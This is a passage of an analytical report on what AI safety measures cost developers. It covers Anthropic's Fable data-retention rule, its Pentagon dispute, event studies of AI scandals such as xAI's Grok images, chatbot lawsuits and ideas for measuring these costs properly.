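There is much less evidence on willingness to pay. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in 2023 about labels certifying that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially for high-stakes decisions. But the systems were hypothetical, and participants didn't have to pay for them. No published experiment seems to have asked people to spend their own money on a safer chatbot when a cheaper or more capable one was available. There isn't a good experiment on business buyers, even a hypothetical one.

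Model marketplaces record which models users choose. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models, published a study with Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 that covered about 100 trillion tokens of use. Role-playing made up more than half of open models' tokens, and the researchers suggested that looser content filters were part of the attraction. This is some evidence that developers with strict filters give up the role-playing market, though open models are also cheap and easy to customize.

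The study also found that models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. The expensive models were usually better, so we can't conclude that customers hardly care about price. Nobody seems to have used such data to estimate how demand changes when a developer tightens or loosens a model's safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI can be roughly compared at the top of the market. Their best public models tied on an independent index of capability in late November, and Parekh reports that both had the same list price. If buyers highly valued Anthropic's better safety grade, a C+ to OpenAI's C, the company could presumably have charged more. But the difference in grades is small. Large customers also often negotiate discounts, so the prices they pay may differ in either direction.

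### Fable's data-retention terms

The 30-day retention rule on Anthropic's Fable models is the clearest recent case of a safety measure that deterred business customers. From June 9, 2026, the company kept all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, on every platform where it sold them. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule affected organizations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company had promised not to store their traffic.

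Anthropic called the rule part of its safety work, and that seems right. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts. Each request may look harmless, so a system that checks requests one at a time and then deletes them will miss the pattern. The rule also had some value to customers, because the same monitoring can reveal stolen passwords, but Anthropic could have made it optional. A company interested only in making the model more useful would probably not have forced the rule on banks and law firms that objected.

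The rule reduced the use of Fable. Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* that Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using the model within days of the launch. Financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms could not adopt Fable because of their own privacy obligations, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found the rule difficult.

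Anthropic could lose Fable users without losing customers, because its other models kept their old terms. A bank, for example, could go on using Claude Opus. If organizations that needed zero retention would have provided 10% of third-quarter revenue, and a fifth of that money went to rivals because of the rule, Anthropic would have lost about $340 million, or 2% of its revenue for the quarter. The 10% and the one-fifth are invented, but the loss would have to be several times larger to explain much of the slowdown.

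The timing is also inconclusive. Nobody could use Fable from June 12 to July 1 because of the government's export order, so the rule can't have reduced its sales then. July was a strong month even though the rule was in force. Growth slowed in August and September, but Anthropic started to relax the rule on September 1. However, large organizations can take months to approve a new model, so sales lost in the summer might have appeared in the accounts only later.

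In August OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its frontier models without retaining customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic followed on September 1 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse across sessions, but customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review anything suspicious. Eligible customers got zero retention on Fable until the new system was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23 businesses could keep the data on their own servers.

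Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, though customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud company for the space. If the new system detects misuse as well as the old rule did, most of the competitive cost came from how Anthropic first designed the measure, not from monitoring itself. But Anthropic's staff no longer have to review suspicious activity, and a customer's staff may be slower to report a colleague.

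The company knows which customers had zero-retention agreements and how much each spent before and after June. It could use those records to estimate how much business it lost because of the rule, but it hasn't published a figure.

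## What Anthropic lost and gained in its dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon and would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every military contractor, while Anthropic's app rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic's executives have given figures under oath for the losses they expected from the refusal. The dispute is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on a single safety commitment, though it falls short of one in several ways.

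### The refusal and the penalty

US defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, always under terms that ruled out those two uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept its bans on those two uses.

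On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic replied that the threats were contradictory because the first implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was dangerous.

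Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. But the formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, covered only work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

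The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the opposite way under the other law. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

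The practical result of the split has changed little since MeriTalk described it in April. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for all their other work.

### Losses claimed under oath

Three Anthropic executives described the damage in statements filed with the lawsuits. The amounts below come from The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

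| What the executives described | Amount | State of the loss in March |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million a year | expected immediately |
| All public-sector business | more than $500 million a year | could shrink or disappear |
| Anthropic's whole business in 2026 | "multiple billions" | forecast |
| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | more than $100 million | partner had switched to a rival's model |
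| Talks with financial institutions | about $180 million | disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | paused |
| A financial technology company's contract | $5 million | cut from $10 million |

These amounts overlap, so we can't add them up. For example, the $150 million is part of the $500 million, and both are part of the billions. The four named deals come to about $300 million, but most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win. The partner's existing contract was worth only millions a year, and Anthropic had expected the $100 million to follow from it.

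It is not entirely clear that Anthropic lost even its original Pentagon work. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government later argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

The forecast of billions in lost revenue depends on how customers interpreted the government's announcements. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, as saying that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers thought the ban covered only work for the Pentagon. If they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts, he said, the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers. Rao's team weighted the losses by how likely each customer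 was to interpret the ban broadly.

Suppose, in an invented example, that customers with government contracts had planned to spend $8 billion on Claude in 2026, and that those who took the wider view would cut their spending by 75%. If half of the planned spending came from customers who took the wider view, Anthropic would lose $3 billion. If 5% did, it would lose $300 million. An honest forecast of billions in losses in early March could therefore be out of date by April, after Lin's injunction had given nervous customers a reason to stay.

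Anthropic also had an incentive to estimate large losses, because a company seeking a preliminary injunction has to show that it will suffer harm that a later payment couldn't repair. Four days before the executives' statements reached the court, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Each statement suited its audience, but both could be true, since Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered and Rao was predicting how frightened customers would behave.

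The statements are better evidence than an interview because lying under oath is a crime. The specific claims, such as the contract cut from $10 million to $5 million, are more reliable than the forecast because the government could have checked them. Lin noted that the government had not rebutted the forecast, but its lawyers could get Anthropic's customer records only through the case, and they focused on other arguments.

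### Revenue after the forecast

Anthropic's revenue grew so fast after February that even the loss of all its Pentagon business would not be visible in the totals, so the growth doesn't show that the dispute cost nothing. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that the company's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled to a full year, went from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about the start of June. At that pace, the company was adding $150 million of annualized revenue about every half day.

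Somewhat larger losses would also be hard to detect in Anthropic's revenue. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter, and second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. If the dispute cost Anthropic $500 million in the second quarter, revenue would otherwise have been about $12.1 billion, more than double the first quarter's in either case.

In arguing against a permanent injunction, the government wrongly treated Anthropic's higher valuation as a sign that the company wasn't suffering. Lin answered that the company had done well because her earlier order had blocked the penalty. The widest ban, on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, was in force for only 27 days, so revenue since then doesn't show what the ban would have cost Anthropic if it had lasted.

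We can rule out some of the worst possibilities. Rao warned that investors might lose confidence and make it harder for Anthropic to pay for its next models, but in late May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. Investors might have paid even more without the dispute. A loss of $3 billion would equal about 9% of the $33 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. Such a loss is possible only if the company would otherwise have grown even faster while it was already struggling to find enough computing power. That shortage would also have reduced the loss from a customer leaving, as it does the loss from a delay, because Anthropic could sell the freed capacity to someone else.

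### What consumers did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. Users reacted immediately, according to estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day. Claude reached first place in the App Store the same day, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

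Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday, a total increase of 60%. Its US downloads doubled over those two days, and its daily users rose by about 27% from Thursday to Sunday.

The 295% rise in deletions makes OpenAI's loss look much larger than it was, because only a small share of users normally delete the app. If one user in 1,000 deletes it on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week, so most of that fall was probably the usual weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so if only 1% of its users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

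Claude was already climbing the App Store rankings before the refusal, from 124th on January 28 to somewhere in the twenties by February 22, four days before Amodei's public statement. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl on February 8 and had recently made switching easier by letting new users import their memories from another chatbot. The last twenty or so places are the hardest to climb because the top apps have far more downloads. The dispute therefore probably made a large difference, but we can't credit it with the whole rise from 124th.

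Google had no part in the dispute, so downloads of its Gemini app give a rough idea of how much interest in AI apps was rising anyway. Gemini's US downloads rose by 9%, compared with a daily average of 2% over the previous month. Claude's increases were 37% and 51%. Some of Gemini's new users may have been people leaving ChatGPT, though, so the dispute may have contributed to Gemini's increase too.

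Lee's figures end on March 3, too soon to show how many of the new users stayed, which matters more than the size of the surge. To replace $150 million a year, Anthropic would need 625,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year, before any app store commission. If they all left after one month, they would bring in only $12.5 million. Anthropic's later growth doesn't show how many stayed either, because most of its revenue comes from businesses.

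### What the episode can measure

The episode is useful evidence because the Pentagon's demand came from outside Anthropic and applied to every AI supplier. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic kept the same two limits it had applied for years, but in February the government raised the penalty for keeping them.

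But Anthropic chose to refuse, perhaps partly because its federal sales were small next to its commercial sales and its product was hard to replace. In March, a day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos. A developer that had a weaker model or depended more on government contracts might have lost much more.

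OpenAI isn't a good comparison, because the dispute affected it too. It gained a government customer and lost some consumers, while Anthropic did the reverse. If a $150 million contract moves from one company to the other, the gap between their revenues changes by $300 million, although each company's revenue changes by only $150 million. People were also deleting ChatGPT because of what OpenAI had agreed to, so Anthropic might have gained far fewer users if no rival had signed a deal that weekend.

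The penalty makes it even harder to generalize from this case. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms buys from someone else. In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have done the same, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the main problem was trust and that Anthropic might introduce new limits later. In the accounting identity, the lost Pentagon contracts count as markets given up. The fintech company that halved its contract was not asking to use Claude for weapons, so its $5 million is a separate loss that the government caused by frightening Anthropic's other customers.

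The courts disagree about what the government was punishing. Lin found that it had acted mainly because Anthropic argued in public. She noted that the limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company high security clearances. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. If Lin is right, a quieter company could have kept the same two limits and lost only the contract, so most of the multibillion-dollar cost came from speaking out. If the government is right, the cost came from the limits themselves or from the suspicion they created.

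### Whether limits on use are safety measures

Anthropic treats limits on use as one of three layers of protection, along with safety training and automatic monitoring, according to the California district court. In the military version of Claude, the limits on use are only a promise in a contract. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks the model to do and has no technical means of stopping it.

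The two limits have different justifications. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human supervision. That is close to ordinary quality control, since no army wants a weapon that picks the wrong target. But a customer would normally decide how much unreliability to accept. The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the model worked perfectly. Anthropic was concerned that AI makes it possible to watch people in ways that existing law was not written to address.

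Critics regard both limits as an attempt by a private company to control the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking on essential military work and then keeping control over lawful uses of its product. This is a serious argument about who should decide, but it doesn't change whether the limits count as safety measures. Under the definition used here, a limit that a developer adopts to prevent harm, and that makes the product less useful to a paying customer, is a safety measure even if the developer had no right to impose it.

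It is much less certain whether the limits reduced any harm. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon uses another model for the same purpose, the limits have hurt Anthropic without protecting anyone, unless its example leads others to refuse as well.

We can also learn very little from the episode about the cost of testing, refusal training or delayed release. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions on military use, so its losses are the marginal cost of keeping the last two, which were the ones the Pentagon most objected to.

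### Political retaliation as a business risk

Anthropic warned in its October prospectus of risks beyond the Pentagon. It said its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The possible consequences it listed were investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. It also said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

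Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra contractual protections. The executives had described the same reactions in March, and the company still listed them as risks after eight months of growth.

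Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that such warnings are routine, particularly for companies that sell to the government, so they are weak evidence of how large the risk is. An unwelcome government decision, such as the export order that took Fable offline for three weeks in June, counts as a loss from the dispute only if officials would have spared a company with different politics.

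The dispute may also hurt developers that weren't involved in it. The September ruling widened the range of conduct that can make a company a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their legal position, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from the government and thinks that insisting on a usage limit carries a 10% risk of a $3 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $300 million, three times its annual government revenue, so the developer will probably drop the limit without being threatened.

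## What accidents and scandals cost developers

A developer can also lose money by taking too little care, through lawsuits, fines, bans and departing customers. In the accounting identity, preventing them counts as losses avoided, and the expected saving is

**saving = (probability of the accident without the measure − probability with it) × loss if it happens**

Suppose extra monitoring costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $4 billion scandal from 5% to 3%. The expected saving is 0.02 × $4 billion, or $80 million a year, which leaves the developer $30 million better off on average. In most years there would have been no scandal even without the monitoring, so managers see only the $50 million expense.

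They can't easily check the two percentages either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 3%, a researcher would need about 3,000 company-years of data, or 300 years of records from ten developers. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The size of the loss is easier to study, because some accidents have already happened.

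### How an event study works

An event study estimates the loss from how a company's share price moves when the news comes out. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes how expert witnesses do this in court. The experts first use past data to estimate how the shares usually move with the market and the industry. They then use the market's and industry's movements on the day of the news to predict the return the shares would probably have had without it. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

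News may leak early or take time to affect the share price, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days. In a hypothetical example, a company is worth $1 trillion and its shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves.

| Day | Market | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
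| After the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| **Cumulative** | | | | **−3.0%** |

The scandal seems to have cost shareholders $30 billion, or 3% of the company's value, but a change of that size could be due to chance. If the company's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a three-day total has one of about 2.6 points (1.5 × √3) and would move up or down by 3 points or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The loss would have to exceed 5.1%, or $51 billion, to be significant at the 5% level. An event study of one scandal at one very large company can therefore miss a loss of tens of billions of dollars.

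The textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out that an abnormal return, even a statistically significant one, shows how investors reacted, which may differ from the lasting change in the company's value. In recent research on corporate takeovers, the two had essentially no correlation.

### The $277 billion estimate for cyber incidents

Researchers can detect smaller losses by averaging many incidents. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied 167 cyberattacks, data leaks and similar events at 73 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Share prices fell by an average of 0.89% over three days, or 0.74% after adjusting for the wider market. That implied a total loss of $277 billion. The average loss was about $1.7 billion per incident but the median was $123 million, so a few huge companies accounted for most of the total.

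Before corrections, the average falls were 1.9 to 2.6 times their standard errors, close to or above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. After Maréchal and colleagues corrected for two biases, the ratios were between 0.2 and 1.2, and none was significant.

One bias arises because share prices swing more when there is news. A researcher who measures normal volatility on quiet days will underestimate how far a price could move by chance on an eventful one. If the standard deviation on news days is twice that on quiet days, the correct ratio of the price move to its standard deviation is half what the researcher calculated.

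The other bias arises because many of the companies were technology companies, whose shares tend to rise and fall together, so 100 incidents provide less information than 100 unrelated ones would. If the average correlation between companies' unexplained returns is *r*, the standard error of an average over *n* companies should be √(1 + (n − 1) × r) times what it would be if the returns were independent. The average correlation in this study was only 0.012, but with 100 companies that would raise the standard error by 48%.

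After the corrections, the best estimate is still a fall of almost 1%, with a wider margin of error, so cyber incidents may still have a cost. Data breaches stood out, with an average fall of about 1.3%, but they were one of eleven types of incident the researchers tested. With eleven independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result 43% of the time.

Direct costs tend to be much smaller than these falls in market value. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2016 study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents in which the median cost was $170,000, about what a typical company spends on computer security in a year. If a company expects to lose only that much, a modest security budget may be rational.

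### News that moves rivals too

Event studies have a further problem when news about one company changes the value of its competitors. In July 2020, the chipmaker Intel announced a long delay to its next manufacturing process. Its shares fell sharply and those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's gain would have raised any industry index that included it, increasing Intel's predicted return and making Intel's loss look too large. If Intel fell 3% and AMD's gain raised the index 1%, a researcher who expected Intel to match the index would report a loss of 4%.

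A rival's shares can also move in the same direction as the company's. In June 2021 Biogen's shares jumped when US regulators approved its Alzheimer's drug, and Eli Lilly's rose too because it was developing a similar one. If the index includes such rivals, comparing the company with it understates the effect. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected rivals out of the index, comparing the company only with the whole market, or looking at price movements within the day.

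Measuring the competitive cost of safety requires looking at how an accident affects rivals as well as the developer that had it. If customers leave that developer for a rival, it falls behind by its own loss plus the rival's gain. If the accident frightens people away from all chatbots, every developer loses customers and none falls behind the others. The two cases are hard to tell apart using share prices, because Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. A listed rival may gain customers from an accident while losing money on its investment in the developer that had it.

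### First studies of AI incidents

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, and a fall of 0.13% across the financial industry. The sample was five American companies. A loss of 85% at one of them and 5% at each of the others would give almost the same average, so the result is weak evidence about a typical incident.

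*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026), a larger study, looked at investors' fears before any accident. It compared American companies outside the technology sector around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the next two weeks, shares of companies with poor ratings for social and environmental conduct did about 4 percentage points worse than shares of those with good ratings. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors demand a higher return from companies that manage AI risks badly. If so, prevention would be worth more than the expected-value formula suggests.

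But every company in the study had the same event date. On that day the head of the US Federal Reserve also signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 index rose by about 3%. A similar gap after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 makes it less likely that the first was a coincidence. However, the study covers companies that use AI, and a developer's investors may react differently.

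### xAI's image scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

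The visible losses have been small for a company of this size. xAI raised $20 billion in early January, while the scandal was in the news. The rocket company SpaceX then merged with xAI and raised another $75 billion by selling shares in June (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). On the day those shares began trading, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit fakes still on the platform.

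By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, only some of them from complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation the company was seeking. An event study couldn't have detected a loss that small even if SpaceX had been publicly traded at the time.

Revenue doesn't clearly show the scandal's effect either. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the unit containing X and xAI earned $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone used to earn in a quarter. Advertisers had been leaving since Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, so most of the decline probably came before the scandal.

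Fines could still change the total. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum penalties of 6% of a large platform's worldwide annual turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act and 10% of qualifying revenue under Britain's Online Safety Act. If regulators counted only the X and xAI unit's revenue, annualized from its first quarter, those limits would be about $200 million and $330 million. If they counted all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the limits would be $1.1 billion and $1.9 billion. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. In December Vergnolle asked whether Europe would enforce its existing rules.

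SpaceX also disclosed that it had lost access to some markets, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It gave no figure for the revenue lost.

A loss that is small for SpaceX may still be larger than the cost of preventing it. If a tenth of the legal reserve was for Grok's images, that is $53 million, enough to pay for a good filter and a large team of moderators. But a stricter filter would also have reduced income from users who wanted fewer restrictions, and SpaceX hasn't published that figure either.

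### Lawsuits over chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Other families and state attorneys general followed. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine lawsuit, so the case may have made the product safer at the company's expense.

There is no sign that the suits drove many users away. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and 800 million in October. Growth might have been faster without the suits.

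The legal cost is unknown. If OpenAI paid 100 families $10 million each, the $1 billion total would equal about nine days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A court order could cost more than the damages, for instance by requiring the company to check every user's age or to end conversations that many customers want.

The largest known payments were for harms that courts can count. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta paid $650 million to settle a case about Facebook's face recognition under an Illinois law that sets a fixed sum for each violation. It is much harder for a family that blames a chatbot for a death to prove that the chatbot caused it.

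### An accident that closed a business

The robotaxi company Cruise lost far more from a single accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

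Cruise's fines came to only about $2 million, but it never restarted its driverless taxi service. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise had been losing over $2 billion a year, so General Motors might have stopped anyway. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

Cruise needed a permit that the state could withdraw within weeks, while chatbot developers in most countries can operate without one. This probably explains much of the difference between Cruise's losses and xAI's, and it suggests that how much an accident costs a developer depends more on regulators' powers than on how badly people were hurt.

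Investors, too, can punish a harmless mistake more than a harmful one. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error about a telescope in an advertisement. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% in one day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Microsoft had presented its AI search engine the day before, so investors were probably more worried about Google falling behind its competitors than about the error itself.

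### Harm that costs the developer little

Much of the harm from AI may never cost the company responsible anything. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had described in filings with the US securities regulator. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after.

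Companies have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their silence suggests that they expected these harms to cost them little. But the study didn't measure costs, and some companies may have left out risks that did threaten their profits. What counts as important also depends on a company's size, since a $100 million loss could ruin a small developer but be too small for Alphabet to mention.

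The law affects who pays for fraud. Companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 42% of fraud cases. Many of these cases involved someone misusing an AI system, for instance to run fake celebrity advertisements on Facebook. The victims lose their savings, and US law largely protects the platform from liability for what other people post.

Some losses fall on the developer's customers. *RealHarm* (2025) reviewed publicly reported failures of chatbots and other language-model applications, and found damage to the deploying company's reputation in almost 90% of them and legal liability in just over 10%. Relying on news reports probably inflates the first figure. A shop whose chatbot insults people may have to take it offline, but the developer of the underlying model loses money only if the shop cancels its contract or demands compensation.

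### Losses too large to insure

A developer can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it causes. If a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, a safety measure that lowers its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $5 billion a year to society. A developer worth $1.2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November, would save at most $1.2 billion a year. Its shareholders would therefore lose money on the measure if it cost $2 billion a year, even though society would benefit.

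Insurance could narrow this gap between private and social cost. An insurer that had to pay for the whole catastrophe would charge careless developers more. The measure would then lower a developer's premium every year, whether or not anything went wrong. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.01% of the $5 trillion in the example.

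Under the expected-value formula, a developer has good reason to prevent ordinary scandals but much weaker reason to prevent the worst disasters, because an accident that would bankrupt the company costs it no more if the harm is ten times greater.

### Two new share prices

No independent frontier developer had publicly traded shares until 2026. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, began trading on June 12, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed on November 19. OpenAI is still private, which leaves a serious gap in the share-price evidence because Allmendinger and colleagues link more incidents to it than to any listed company except Alphabet.

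Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading, while US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). An event study can't use that rise, because it needs earlier prices to calculate a predicted return. Researchers usually want several months of prices, and by December 4 Anthropic had traded for only 11 days. SpaceX now has several months of prices, but its shares also reflect its rocket and satellite businesses, so news about Grok has to be very important to move them.

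Nobody seems to have published an event study of a safety incident at either company. Such a study would require knowing exactly when investors learned of each incident, and companies rarely announce incidents. AI companies reported only 1.7% of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to Form 8-K, which listed American companies use to report important events within days. The rule would cover only incidents that matter to investors, so harms that cost the company nothing would still go unreported.

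## How the cost could be measured properly

The dispute over corporate social responsibility has lasted for decades partly because researchers had to compare companies that had chosen how responsible to be. Research on AI can avoid some of that problem because a developer can train the same model with and without a safety step, or give random groups of customers different safeguards. The developer also has detailed records of what those customers do next. Four designs could produce credible estimates, though none covers the whole cost.

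### What to measure

A study should start with a specific safety measure, such as delaying a release by 20 days, using 3% of computing power for safety work, or refusing one harmless request in 1,000. Grades like those in the AI Safety Index combine expensive measures with ones that cost little, such as publishing a policy, so a researcher who found that a better grade reduced profit wouldn't know which measures were responsible. Reputation is even less suitable, because a company's success can improve its reputation.

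Specific measures still need exact definitions. The length of a delay depends on when the developer would otherwise have released the model, so managers should write that date down when they decide to wait. A percentage of computing power is meaningful only if the total is defined, as OpenAI's 20% pledge showed. A refusal rate of 5% is alarming if it covers all requests but quite good if it covers only borderline ones.

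Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the outcome for the model, its customers or the company. For the model, they can use test scores and blind preference, meaning which of two answers people prefer when they don't know which model wrote them. For customers, they can track use, spending and cancellations, and for the company, profit and market share. Results can differ between levels, since a company may keep all its customers even if its model scores 2 points lower on an exam.

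### Training the same model twice

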